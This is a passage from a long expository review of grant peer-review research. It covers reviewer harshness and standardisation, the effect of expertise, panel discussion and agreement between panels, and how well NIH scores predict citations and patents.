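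The usual remedy for differences in harshness is to standardise scores, most simply by subtracting each reviewer's own average. If this removed those differences perfectly, the ICC would rise from about .20 to .24, and the reliability of an average of four scores from about .5 to .55. Most of the disagreement would remain, because reviewers also rank proposals differently, and standardising does not change their rankings.

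Standardising can do harm when reviewers score few proposals. Someone who reads three weak proposals will have a low average without being harsh, and subtracting that average makes the proposals look ordinary. With the shares above, and a different random batch for each reviewer, the adjustment improves agreement only if each reviewer scores at least eight proposals. With three each, the expected correlation between two reviewers falls from .20 to .16. Statistical models can reduce the problem by making smaller corrections for reviewers with few scores. Johnson (2008), in *Statistical analysis of the National Institutes of Health peer review system*, estimated that statistical adjustments to NIH panel ratings would change 25% of the funded proposals. This shows how much the choice of method matters near the funding line, but not that the replacement proposals were better.

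Reviewers also differ in how much of the scale they use. A commentary on Cicchetti's article pointed out that this gives some panel members much more influence than others. A member whose scores range from 1 to 9 can move a proposal many places, while one who gives nearly everything a 4 or 5 hardly affects the ranking. The commentator suggested standardising each member's ratings or making everyone sort the proposals into the same fixed distribution. Either method would even out the members' influence without removing their differences of opinion.

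### The same fault, a different penalty

Pier's experiment with NIH applications had raised the possibility that reviewers see the same faults but score them differently. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, tested this using faults they had chosen themselves. They had 605 experienced reviewers each read two summaries of invented applications, written as if by a colleague who had studied the full text. One summary described an application with no weaknesses. The other included a moderate risk in the research plan, in the investigator's experience, or in both.

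Most reviewers scored the risky application worse than the flawless one: 65% when the risk lay with the investigator, 79% when it lay in the plan, and 88% when there were both. But the more risk there was, the more their scores spread out. They largely agreed that the risk was a drawback and disagreed about how many points it should cost. (The 35% who did not penalise an inexperienced investigator may have missed the problem or thought it unimportant, and their scores can't show which.)

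Describing the risk more precisely did not make reviewers agree more. The summary with a risky plan explained that the later experiments could not go ahead if the first ones revealed serious side effects. The summary with a risky investigator was vaguer about the consequences, yet its scores varied less. When a summary included any risk, reviewers also gave the research environment lower scores, although its description had not changed, and the scores for significance and innovation affected the overall score less.

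Neither the reviewers' openness to experience, which Gallo and Schmaling measured with a questionnaire as a stand-in for risk tolerance, nor the reviewers' own descriptions of how strict they were predicted their overall scores. But reviewers who scored the flawless application more harshly also tended to score the risky one more harshly. The variance between reviewers in one of the study's models implies that this general harshness accounted for about 28% of the disagreement, more than at the medical school but still less than half. Gallo and Schmaling also report an ICC of .15 as a sign of low agreement, but it appears to measure how similar one reviewer's two scores were after allowing for other factors, so it is not comparable with the ICCs for agreement between reviewers.

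Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, and a summary of 300–400 words is a poor substitute for an application. But everyone in a group read the same short text, so differences in how people read a long document can't explain the spread.

Stafford suspects that something similar happened in the Volkswagen Foundation's trial of review by applicants. He writes that the proposals may have been so close in quality that reviewers could not tell the best from the very best, but he thinks it more likely that reviewers applied different standards, with some caring most about the methods and others about the possible impact or the reasons a project might fail. Each reviewer had to combine these judgments into one number.

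When reviewers have different preferences, the result can depend on chance even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 60% of the eligible reviewers prefer a modest project with sound methods, and 40% prefer a bold one with shakier methods. If three reviewers chosen at random decide by majority vote, the bold project wins 35% of the time.

Stafford adds that no number of extra reviewers would have produced a stable ranking in the trial. That is too strong as a general rule, because average scores stabilize as reviewers are added, whatever their reasons for differing, and so does the ranking unless proposals are tied. But he is right that the average would not mean the same thing as in a guessing game, where people's estimates of, for example, the height of the Eiffel Tower scatter around the true height. A proposal's average score settles on a compromise between standards, which depends on how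 many eligible reviewers favor each one.

### What specialists see

The medical school recruited reviewers from inside and outside the disease area to find out whether knowledge of a topic changes the score. Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each reviewer was to a proposal's topic by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the reviewer's publications. The closest reviewers scored a proposal about one point lower than those furthest away (0.86 or 1.10, depending on the statistical model). Because reviewers were assigned at random, differences between the proposals are unlikely to explain the gap.

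They considered three explanations:

- **Less knowledge means more error.** Distant reviewers' scores should then be more scattered but not higher on average. They were higher and no more scattered.
- **Reviewers protect their own interests.** Rivalry should then be strongest towards the very closest proposals, or towards close proposals that are also novel. The effect instead grew steadily with closeness and did not depend on novelty.
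- **Specialists notice more.** If a proposal's promise is obvious to everyone but its problems are not, people who know the subject will find more to criticise.

They favoured the third explanation, which fits best. But the support is indirect because it comes from patterns in the scores, not a record of the faults that reviewers found. Mild rivalry that increased steadily with closeness could produce a similar pattern.

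Reviewers' distance from the topic matters to an applicant who happens to get three close specialists while a competitor gets three outsiders, but it explains very little of the overall disagreement. It would make two randomly chosen reviewers differ by only about a third of a point, while the scores had a standard deviation of 2.6. Distance accounts for about 1–2% of the variation among scores for the same proposal.

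Boudreau and colleagues also found that ranking proposals by the closest experts' scores, instead of by the average of all reviewers' scores, moved them by 32 places on average, which they called "staggering". But a single score is noisy whoever gives it. If the expert ranking used one reviewer per proposal, the bell-curve model predicts a shift of about 34 places even with reviewers picked at random. So the 32-place shift may be only weak evidence that expertise affects scores.

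Other studies of how expertise affects scores have had different results. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013) found that NIH evaluators favoured projects in their own area and were also better at judging them. Stafford reports no association between expertise and scores in the Volkswagen Foundation trial. NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss them in a meeting, whereas the medical school's reviewers did neither. This may be why familiarity helped applicants at the NIH and hurt them at the medical school.

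### Is there a consensus to find?

In his comment on Cicchetti's article, Stephen Cole, one of the researchers behind the 1981 experiment, attributed low reliability to a lack of consensus among scientists rather than to bias or a badly run review system. He argued that scientists agree about the established core of their subject, but that no discipline has much consensus at the research frontier, and that reviewers' scores accurately reflect this.

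Physics journals accept most submissions, while sociology journals reject most. Cole attributed this difference to journal space and custom, whereas sociologists had taken it as a sign that physicists agree more about good work. Physicists would rather publish some weak papers than reject good ones, and they let readers ignore what is not useful. As evidence that physicists disagree too, Cicchetti had cited the editors of *Physical Review Letters*, who said that two referees agreed on acceptance or rejection for only 10–15% of submissions. This low figure presumably counts requests for revision as disagreement. The similar ICCs for physicists and economists in the 1981 experiment also support Cole.

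Cicchetti's article had recommended using more reviewers, but Cole doubted that following their average opinion would improve decisions, because most reviewers might reject work that contradicts current thinking.

Harnad went further and argued that disagreement is good for science. "Agreement is for what is already established scientific history", he had written in 1979, and researchers make progress by criticising and testing one another's ideas. He also thought that disagreement between reviewers could make a programme director's decision more valid, though he called this an empirical question. Any such benefit depends on directors using the comments well.

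Harnad and Cole can both be right, since Harnad is thinking of the director, who can learn from a disagreement, and Cole is thinking of the applicant, who may lose a grant because of it.

If the frontier argument is right, reviewers should disagree most about work close to the frontier, as Boudreau expects. His own earlier experiment found no sign of this. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature, and scores for the most novel fifth of proposals were no more spread out than scores for the rest. This may be because all 150 proposals were new hypotheses and therefore already at the frontier, or because unusual keyword pairs are a crude sign of an original idea.

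They did find a shared penalty for high novelty. Among proposals from the host university, scores rose with modest novelty but fell sharply for the most novel fifth. Nobody can vary a proposal's novelty while keeping its quality the same, so the lower scores may reflect either worse ideas or a bias against novelty.

### Carelessness or real division?

Low agreement alone can't show whether a field is divided or its reviewers read too quickly. Three kinds of data would help.

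The most direct evidence of why reviewers disagree would come from asking them to score the same proposals again after they had forgotten their first scores. Suppose that two reviewers' scores have a correlation of .3. If one reviewer's first and second scores also had a correlation of .3, the disagreement would come from momentary causes such as haste, mood or guesswork. If that correlation were .8, lasting differences between reviewers would account for about five-sevenths of the disagreement.

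Researchers could also check whether the same reviewers repeatedly side with each other. If reviewers disagree because their standards differ, two who both liked a proposal that most others disliked should tend to agree about other disputed proposals. Careless mistakes would not produce this pattern. The medical school's data would suit this test because about 14 people scored each batch of 15 proposals.

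Third, researchers could plant faults in proposals and ask reviewers afterwards whether they had noticed each one. Reviewers who missed a fault were inattentive or lacked the knowledge to spot it, while those who noticed it and still gave a high score had a different standard.

The evidence leans towards lasting differences between reviewers. Specialists disagreed more than other reviewers in the Norwegian data, whereas they should agree more if hurried or ignorant reviewers caused most of the disagreement. At the medical school, reviewers' closeness to the topic made no difference to how much they disagreed. Norwegian reviewers required to review in depth agreed only slightly better than others. In Gallo and Schmaling's experiment, most reviewers responded to a planted risk but gave it different weight. None of these studies measured how often reviewers would contradict themselves if they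 reviewed the same proposal again, so carelessness may still account for a substantial share of the disagreement.

### Is a divided review a good sign?

A funder might want to use reviewer disagreement if it carries information. One popular idea is that bold proposals split reviewers while safe ones get steady approval, so a funder that ranks by average score will miss bold work.

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked whether scientists would choose projects differently from a funder that looks only at average scores. In their first experiment, 313 biomedical researchers with NIH grants each ranked four sets of four projects. Each project had a real title and abstract, along with 30 review scores that Carson and colleagues had generated and assigned at random. Participants also saw the average of the scores and a measure of their spread.

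Participants strongly preferred projects with high average scores, but they also preferred projects whose reviewers disagreed. An increase of one standard deviation in the average raised a project's chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of 33%. The same increase in the variance of the scores raised it by 1.8 percentage points. Participants would accept an average 0.1 points lower on the nine-point scale if the variance was 1 higher. They showed no special preference for projects whose reviewers had split into two opposing groups.

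The preference for projects that had divided other reviewers was stronger among people who knew the subject, even though specialists were the harsher markers at the medical school. For participants whose own grants overlapped more than usual with a project's topic, variance counted 16% as much as the average score, compared with about 10% for a typical participant and almost nothing for those far from the topic.

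In a second experiment, 250 other scientists chose four projects out of ten and then had to give one up. They tended to drop a project with more divided reviews than the ones they kept. This fits an earlier statement by Francis Collins, then NIH's director, that peer review becomes more conservative when money is tight. When the scientists could add a fifth project instead, they did not favour projects with divided reviews.

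Even a modest preference can change a ranking. Two projects in the first experiment both averaged 6.3 (on a reversed scale where 9 is best), near the middle of the list. Under the scientists' preferences, the one with the more divided reviews would move up to the 63rd percentile and the other down to the 44th. Carson and colleagues calculated that applying the scientists' preferences would replace about 4–6% of funded projects, or about 10% if funders used the specialists' preferences instead.

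These were hypothetical choices by the 9% of invited scientists who completed the experiments, and they show what scientists want, not whether divided reviews identify better research. Variance is also hard to estimate from a few reviews. Participants saw 30 scores per project, enough to estimate the variance to within about a quarter of its true value. With three reviewers, the typical error is as large as the variance itself, so a funder that rewarded variance would often favor projects whose scores differed by chance.

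Disagreement among reviewers probably isn't a sign that a proposal is bold, either. Reviewers at the medical school disagreed no more about the most novel proposals than about others, while adding a weakness to Gallo and Schmaling's summaries increased disagreement.

Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, examined the citations of 227 biomedical projects that had won funding after review by AIBS, usually by about ten people. Projects with divided reviews had neither more citations on average nor more extreme successes and failures. If division were a sign of a risky project with a possible high return, at least one of these should have been true.

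But only 11% of applications had won funding, so nearly all the applications in that sample had good scores from most reviewers, and the disagreement usually came from one critic. The most interesting cases, such as an application with one enthusiast and nine doubters, would have been rejected, and nobody knows what they would have produced. Barnett and colleagues also point out that it matters what reviewers disagree about. Disagreement about the methods may mean that the study won't work at all, while disagreement about the goals may mean that one reviewer saw a value the others missed. The variance of the scores is the same in both cases, so only the written reviews can distinguish them.

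## Does discussion in a panel make the outcome more reliable?

Reviewers who disagree about a proposal may change their scores after discussing it. One may realize that they misread the plan, or may tell the others that another laboratory has already tried the method and failed. Expecting a meeting may also make reviewers prepare better. *Meetings that matter* (Oxley, 2025), an exploratory study of grant panels, found that members could read applications more systematically when they expected a discussion, because they cared about their reputation with colleagues.

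The worry is that members influence one another. People who have talked to each other no longer make independent errors, so averaging their scores removes less of the error. If the errors of n members have a correlation of c, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent judges:

equivalent number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) c)

If panel members' errors have a correlation of .1, a panel of ten is about as reliable as five independent judges. If the correlation is .5, the panel is less reliable than two independent judges, and even a panel of a thousand would be no more reliable than two. At NIH, most voting members haven't studied the application closely, so a panel of 20 or more starts with about three informed opinions.

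### How far scores move

Scores can change after a panel discusses an application. Martin, Kopstein and Janice (2010), in *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications*, compared the average of the three assigned reviewers' preliminary scores with the whole panel's final score for 1,395 NIH applications and found a correlation of .78. For about a fifth of the applications, the final score fell outside the range of the preliminary ones, more often on the worse side. About 13% of the applications ended up in roughly the best quarter after a change large enough to matter for funding.

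*Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates from other studies that discussion moves 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. If 20 of 100 proposals can be funded and discussion moves 10 across the line, five move up and five move down, so a quarter of the proposals that would have won without discussion lose their grants. Discussion could produce these figures by correcting errors or by adding them.

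Reviewers seem to change their assessments less when they only read each other's comments. At ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile, reviewers now rank requests for observing time remotely and may revise their rankings after reading what others wrote. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) reports that they changed only 6.5% of their rankings.

### Why agreement inside a panel proves little

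Panel members' scores are usually closer together after a discussion. This alone does not make the outcome more reliable, because reliability depends on whether a different panel would have made the same decision. The invented example below adds a second panel to the three reviewers and three proposals used earlier (10 is the best score). In each panel, everyone adopts the score of the member who speaks first, whose private score is listed first.

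| Proposal | Panel 1, private scores | Average | After discussion | Panel 2, private scores | Average | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 7, 5 | 7 | 9 | 5, 8, 8 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 4, 8, 3 | 5 | 4 | 7, 3, 5 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2, 1, 6 | 3 | 2 | 3, 2, 4 | 3 | 3 |

Before the discussion, members disagree with each other, but the two panels' averages are identical and both would fund A. Afterwards, each panel is unanimous, but Panel 2 now funds B.

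If a single score has a reliability of a third, as with the NSF physicists, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a correlation of .60 between the averages of two panels of three. If the members of each panel converge on their first speaker's score, the correlation falls to .33, because each verdict is one person's opinion. If they converge on their own average, it stays at .60. If every panel found the consensus score of the whole field, it would rise to 1. Members agree perfectly within each panel in all three cases, so only comparing the verdicts of separate panels can distinguish them.

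### Two panels in Finland

In *Panel discussion does not improve reliability of peer review for medical research grant proposals*, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels, and both panels judged the 65 proposals to the Academy of Finland mentioned earlier. Two members of each panel first scored a proposal separately on a six-point scale, and the panel then discussed it and gave a final score.

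Within the panels, the two separate scores for a proposal differed by at least two points for 40% of proposals in one panel and 36% in the other. The two panels' final scores after discussion differed by at least two points for 26% of proposals. When Fogelholm and colleagues averaged each pair of separate scores instead, the panels differed by that much for only 14%.

The drop from 26% to 14% makes averaging look better than it was. An average of two scores is seldom extreme, so large gaps between averages are rare even by chance. Kappa corrects for this, and a version that gives partial credit for near misses was .23 both with and without discussion. The panels agreed with each other somewhat better than single reviewers did, but averaging scores without discussion improved agreement as much. With 65 proposals, the margins of error are wide (.08 to .39 with discussion, .00 to .46 without),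 so a moderate benefit or harm from discussion could have gone undetected.

Obrecht, Tibelius and D'Aloisio (2007), in *Examining the value added by committee discussion in the review of applications*, reached a similar conclusion about a fellowship competition without using a second panel. Two committee members assessed each proposal in depth, using weighted criteria and a detailed rating guide, and the whole committee scored it after hearing them. Discussion and rating by the committee made the process no fairer or more effective than relying on the two members' earlier scores would have. The two members' unusually structured method may have left less for discussion to correct.

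### Four panels, one pool of applications

The experiment on NIH cancer applications, in which individual reviewers hardly agreed, also included panel meetings. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) divided 42 reviewers into four panels that drew on the same applications. Three panels met in person and one met by video. Each panel discussed only the half of its applications that had received better scores from their three assigned reviewers.

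The table shows agreement at each stage, using Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as the ICC.

| Scores | Within panels | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Three assigned reviewers, before discussion | .09 | .23 |
| The same three, after discussion | .55 | .10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | .67 | −.05 |

The first row is what independent reviewers should produce, since the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of .23 for averages of three scores when single scores have a reliability of .09. After discussion, the gap between the highest and lowest of the three reviewers' scores shrank from about 1.9 points to 0.9. But for the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the panels' averages grew from 0.7 points to 1.3.

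The scores published by Pier and colleagues show that discussion left panels about as far apart as any two sets of three reviewers had been at the start. This is a weaker claim than their conclusion that panels agreed less after discussion. A panel discussed an application only if its own three reviewers had scored it well, so the preliminary averages being compared were bound to be close together. For discussed applications, different panels' averages for the same application had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points before the meetings and 0.9 after them. Across all 25 applications, discussed or not, the preliminary figure was about 0.8. The fall in agreement from .23 has a similar cause, because that figure appears to cover all 25 applications. For the 12 that at least two panels discussed, agreement between panels was close to zero both before and after the meetings.

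That is still a small benefit from holding a meeting. Before discussion, one application, which the researchers called "Abel", had average reviewer scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 in three of the panels (1 is best). After discussion, one panel gave Abel the best score of any application it discussed, and another gave it the worst. The fourth panel did not discuss it. One of the four panels did become harsher overall than the rest, and NIH can correct for that by ranking applications within each panel. But ranking would not have resolved the disagreement about Abel, because two panels put it at opposite ends of their lists.

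The recordings suggest how members of a panel can come to agree with each other while separate panels still disagree. In two panels, the reviewers of another application, "Molloy", began with an average score of 3.0. In one panel, the three reviewers had moved to a 4 when the chairperson remarked that the concerns were serious and that "four is a very high score". All three then changed to a 5, and the panel's average also became 5. The other panel's average stayed at 3.0. Under NIH's scale, reviewers decide how many points to mark an application down for a weakness, and Gallo and Schmaling's reviewers also differed on this. Members of a panel can agree on a penalty through discussion, but the penalty can differ between panels.

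NIH's voting procedure adds to the apparent consensus. After a discussion, the three assigned reviewers announce their final scores, and the other members are expected to stay within that range or say that they are scoring outside it. Some of the .67 in the table comes from this rule. The reviewers also knew that their scores would not affect funding, although most rated the meetings as very similar or identical to real ones.

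In a smaller comparison, two panels at the University of California, Irvine, discussed four of the same proposals for pilot grants. Treem, Schneider and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the potential role of community engagement*, found that the panels made different scoring decisions on all four. Both had started with the same scores and comments from earlier reviewers, so the differences must have arisen in the meetings. One panel saw a large amount of existing data as a strength, while the other thought it made the project unsuitable for a pilot grant. One panel included people from outside the university, which might explain some differences, though only scientists argued for changing the scores. Neither panel ranked any of the four high enough to be funded.

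The pattern also appears outside research funding. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes a study from 2000 in which reviewers judged the quality of medical care. Discussion between two reviewers raised agreement within the pair but not between pairs.

Stelmakh and colleagues suspected that the first speaker was to blame and tested this at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. For borderline papers that had divided their reviewers, they randomly chose either the most favourable or the most critical reviewer to open the online discussion, then asked the other to join in. If opening gave a reviewer undue influence, papers with a favourable opener should have been accepted more often, but they found no such effect. The reviewers had already submitted written opinions and held the discussion in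 writing, so a spoken meeting could be different. Still, the result makes the invented example above look extreme. Panels can come to differ from one another without following their first speakers if each converges on a view of its own, such as its chairperson's idea of what a score of 4 means.

### Could discussion improve decisions anyway?

Defenders of panels can reply that agreement between panels is the wrong test, because discussion can make panels more accurate even when it makes them agree less often. Suppose a proposal has a fatal flaw that each reviewer has a one-in-five chance of noticing. Reviewers who notice it give the proposal a 3 out of 10, the others give it an 8, and the funder requires an average of at least 6. Without discussion, a panel of three rejects the proposal only if at least two members notice the flaw, which happens 10% of the time. If the panel discusses the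 proposal and one member who notices the flaw can convince the rest, it rejects the proposal 49% of the time. Two panels would reach the same decision about half the time with discussion and 81% of the time without it, but without discussion that shared decision would nearly always be wrong.

So discussion can improve validity while lowering agreement about a particular proposal. Over a whole competition, though, catching flaws should raise agreement slightly, because panels would separate flawed proposals from sound ones more sharply. If a fifth of the proposals had such a flaw and the rest all got an 8, the correlation between panels would rise from .38 to .43. The Finnish experiment and Pier's were both too small to detect a change of that size, so panels may catch fatal flaws despite those results.

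Low agreement between panels limits how good their decisions can be. If two comparable panels make independent errors, the correlation between their scores and true quality cannot exceed the square root of the correlation between the two panels' scores. If the panels correlate at .25, the limit is .5. Discussion could bring panels closer to that limit, for instance by correcting a prejudice that most reviewers share, but they could exceed it only if discussion also made them agree more with each other.

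The blog post *peer review agreement* makes a different argument for meetings, which is that averaging scores early throws away reviewers' reasons for differing, so reviewers need room to discuss those reasons and agree on a composite view. This is a good argument for hearing the reasons, but it doesn't show that a second group would reach the same composite view after hearing them.

The best evidence that the quality of discussion affects the quality of decisions comes from drug regulation. Committees of outside experts advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on difficult approvals. Their members voted one after another until 2007 and have voted simultaneously since. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016, found that the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% after the change. Members also raised more varied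 topics and directed more of their questions to each other, probably because they could no longer wait to learn from earlier votes. This wider discussion accounted for most of the fall in unanimity. Drugs recommended under simultaneous voting were less likely to be withdrawn later or to need the FDA's strongest safety warning.

In this study, recommendations were better when committee members agreed less. But members held a discussion before voting under both methods, so the study doesn't show whether holding a meeting is better than not holding one. Other changes over those years may have contributed to the result, and the measure counts bad drugs that committees recommended but not good ones they turned down.

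## Do reviewers' scores predict how the research turns out?

The limit that low agreement between panels puts on the quality of their decisions also applies to predicting results. Luck in the choice of reviewers carries no information about how the research will go, so only the consensus part of a panel's average can predict it. If R is the panel-mean reliability, then:

correlation of a panel's average with the outcome = √R × correlation of the consensus score with the outcome

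The last term can't be more than 1, so a panel's scores can't correlate with any outcome more strongly than √R. In the experiment by Forscher and colleagues, the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of .2, which puts the limit at about .45. The highest of the three correlations in the 1981 NSF experiment was .66, which puts it at about .81.

Suppose a funder funds a fifth of the proposals it receives. If its scores had a correlation of .81 with later success, it would fund about 65% of the proposals that would turn out to be in the best fifth. With a correlation of .45 it would fund about 41% of them, and with a random draw 20%. A real funder would do worse than 65% or 41%, because those figures are based on the assumption that the consensus of the field is always right.

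Outcomes are also hard to measure. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a textbook on selecting workers, gives a stricter limit that accounts for this: the square root of the product of the scores' reliability and the outcome measure's reliability. In its example, employers check a test against foremen's ratings, which are inconsistent, so even a good test will seem to predict poorly. If citations measured a project's value with a reliability of .5, the ceiling would fall from .45 to .32. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the limit, but *Standard Formulation*, a guide to the method, advises against it when reliabilities are small, as they often are in grant review.

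### What happened to 137,215 funded grants

Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) did the largest study of whether scores predict results. They followed 137,215 research project grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Each grant had a percentile score, which ranked it among the applications the same study section reviewed that year, with 0 the best. The average score was 14.2, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Li and Agha counted the publications that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those publications up to 2013, and related patents.

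Grants with better scores produced more of every output measured. However, this pattern could have arisen because reviewers gave good scores to applicants with impressive CVs. Li and Agha therefore added controls in stages to test whether scores still predicted output among similar applicants. The table shows how much lower a grant's expected output was when its score was one standard deviation worse.

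| Controls | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| None | −14.6% | −18.6% |
| Study section, year and NIH institute | −8.8% | −19.6% |
| Also the applicant's publications and their citations | −7.4% | −15.2% |
| Also career stage, degrees, earlier grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | −7.3% | −14.8% |

An applicant's publication record explains some of the relationship between scores and citations, but most of the difference in citations remains after all the controls. Reviewers seem to have learned something from the applications that was not in the applicants' CVs. With all the controls, a score one standard deviation worse was also associated with 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1% of their year. This is some evidence that panels do not reward only safe work, at least among the projects they approve.

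The scores were much less useful for predicting how a single grant would turn out. Grants received an average of 291 citations, with a median of 116 and a standard deviation of 574. A fall of 18.6% from the average is 54 citations, which is small compared with the standard deviation and implies a correlation of only about .1.

### Why a reanalysis found so little

Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because NIH's success rates had become so low that most decisions were between applications in this range. They concluded that scores within the range were poor at distinguishing between more and less productive grants.

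The two results are compatible. By Li and Agha's estimate without controls, a grant at the 15th percentile would receive about 18% fewer citations on average than one at the 5th. With so many grants, a difference of that size is easy to detect. But if citations follow a skewed curve with the mean and median given above, the better-scored of two such grants would receive more citations only about 54% of the time. For grants 40 points apart, this would rise to about 66% if the same trend held. Fang and colleagues removed the quarter of the grants that provided nearly all the wide gaps in score.

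Li and Agha found the steepest relationship between scores and results among the very best scores. The average grant produced about 0.05 papers in the top 0.1%, and a grant near percentile 0 produced about that many more than one near the 10th percentile. But most grants produced no such paper whatever their score, so even a doubled chance of one hardly helps to predict a particular grant's results.

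Data from a single NIH institute, which funds heart, lung and blood research, agree with the reanalysis. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports on 6,873 of the institute's grants. When one grant led to a highly cited paper and another did not, the grant with the highly cited paper had the better score only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

This matters more as grants become harder to win. According to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a summary by an association of nursing leaders, the share of established investigators who won NIH's main research grant fell from 27% to 20% in one year, and the share of those within ten years of their graduate degree fell from 26% to 19%. NIH now chooses more often between applications whose scores do little to predict which will do better.

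### Why funded grants are a poor test

Both analyses covered only applications that NIH had funded. Lindner and Nakamura (2015) argue in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* that no such study can test whether peer review works. They had an interest in the answer because they worked at the NIH centre that manages most of the agency's reviews, but their objections are sound.

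Scores can seem to predict results less well than they do when only the best-scoring applications are studied, a problem called range restriction. In 2007 and 2008, NIH funded 17.4% of 39,337 new applications for its main research grant, and 97% of those funded had scores in the best 30 percentiles. The psychologist Robert Thorndike found a large effect of this kind in a test for trainee pilots. Its correlation with success in training was .64 when applicants with all scores were admitted, but only .18 among the 13% with the best scores. For NIH, the bell-curve model suggests that a correlation of .1 among the best-scoring quarter of applications would correspond to about .2 among all of them. That is still low, and it assumes that the trend continues among applications whose results nobody has seen.

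The way NIH makes exceptions for poorly scored applications also makes the scores look less predictive than they are. About 15% of the awards went to applications that would have lost on scores alone. At percentiles 30 to 35, NIH funded only one application in 16, after staff had looked for the most promising ones. Staff also negotiated changes to the projects, so the original score may describe a plan that nobody carried out. Both practices improve the results of poorly scored grants. Li and Agha saw a sign of this in the 1% of their grants with scores worse than 50, which did better than the trend would predict.

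Differences in budget and project length could instead make scores look more predictive than they are. Lindner and Nakamura found that NIH cut the budget and length of poorly scored projects more than those of well-scored ones. Some of the extra papers from better-scored grants may therefore have come from extra money and time, which Li and Agha's main controls did not include.

Also following rejected applicants would widen the range of scores, but it would make funding distort the comparison more, because the winners have a grant and the others may not. A review of 48 studies found some predictive power in 91% of those that included unfunded applicants and 71% of those that did not. The grants themselves could account for part of that difference.

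But the effect of money on publications may be small. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, cite an estimate by Jacob and Lefgren that an NIH grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over five years. Stavropoulou and Viney compared 408 winners of early-career awards from Britain's Medical Research Council with 406 finalists who lost, after weighting the two groups to make them similar. The winners later obtained more research income, but overall they had no more publications or citations. Among women, winners were cited more. Rejected applicants often find support elsewhere, so these results don't show that money is unnecessary for research.

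In 2009, stimulus money let NIH's heart, lung and blood institute fund 165 projects that had fallen just short of its usual funding line, along with 458 that had met it. The 165 received smaller and shorter grants, but Wang reports no detectable difference between the two groups in citation impact per million dollars. This is what one would expect if scores predict little near the line, though a sample of this size could miss a moderate difference.

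### Citations are only part of the value

Lindner and Nakamura also object to using citations as the outcome measure. Scientists often cite a paper because it supports their argument, and they cite striking positive results much more than equally relevant weak ones. Some papers with over a thousand citations have failed to replicate. Reviewers and citing authors may share enthusiasms, in which case scores would predict citations well without predicting lasting value.

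New drugs are a more practical measure. In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Clancy summarises a 2025 study conducted with three other economists. The study identified the lowest-ranked 40% of the grants NIH funded from 1980 to 2007 and looked for links to drugs approved since 2000. Of 557 drugs, 40 had patents that directly acknowledged NIH support, and for 14 of these (35%) the support included a low-ranked grant, according to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*. If scores were unrelated to patents, the share should have been about 40%. Li and Agha's estimate for patents implies about 34%. Forty drugs are too few to choose between these figures, but they do show that the lower-ranked grants produced useful research.

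More than half of the 557 drugs had a patent citing at least one paper from a low-ranked grant. This is weaker evidence, because a patent can cite many papers and one citation doesn't mean the drug depended on the research. Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* reports that the drugs linked to low-ranked grants were no less valuable than the others.

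None of this shows what happens to proposals that reviewers reject, since most are never carried out in the form the reviewers read. Rejected conference papers provide closer evidence, because the work already exists and authors can publish it elsewhere. Wang studied 10,625 papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, and ranked them by average review score. The top papers, equal in number to 1% of the year's acceptances, later ranked 10.7 percentile points higher in citations than a random draw from the rejected papers would have. For a group equal to 10% of acceptances, the advantage was 6.6 points.

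So reviewers' average scores contain some information about how rejected work turns out. But ICLR's reviewers were judging finished papers, which should be easier than judging proposals, and Wang could find citation records for only about 70% of the rejected papers.

According to Lindner and Nakamura, a proper test would require a funder to support projects chosen at random from the whole range of scores and see how they turned out. The funder would knowingly be paying for some proposals that reviewers thought were bad, and no funder had done this when Lindner and Nakamura wrote.

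### The lasting effect of a narrow win

Researchers can learn more about applicants near the funding line by comparing those just above it with those just below. Their scores are almost the same, so chance largely decides who gets funded. If the two groups' careers then diverge, the grant is the likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied Veni, a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhD graduates. The Matthew effect is sociologist Robert Merton's term for the tendency of recognition to go to scientists who already have it. The Dutch Research Council funded strictly by rank, and Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

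| Later result | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a Vidi, the council's next grant up | 40% | 59% |
| Won a Vidi | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10–16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also received an average of about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, or more than twice as much. There was no such gap between neighbouring applicants on the same side of the line.

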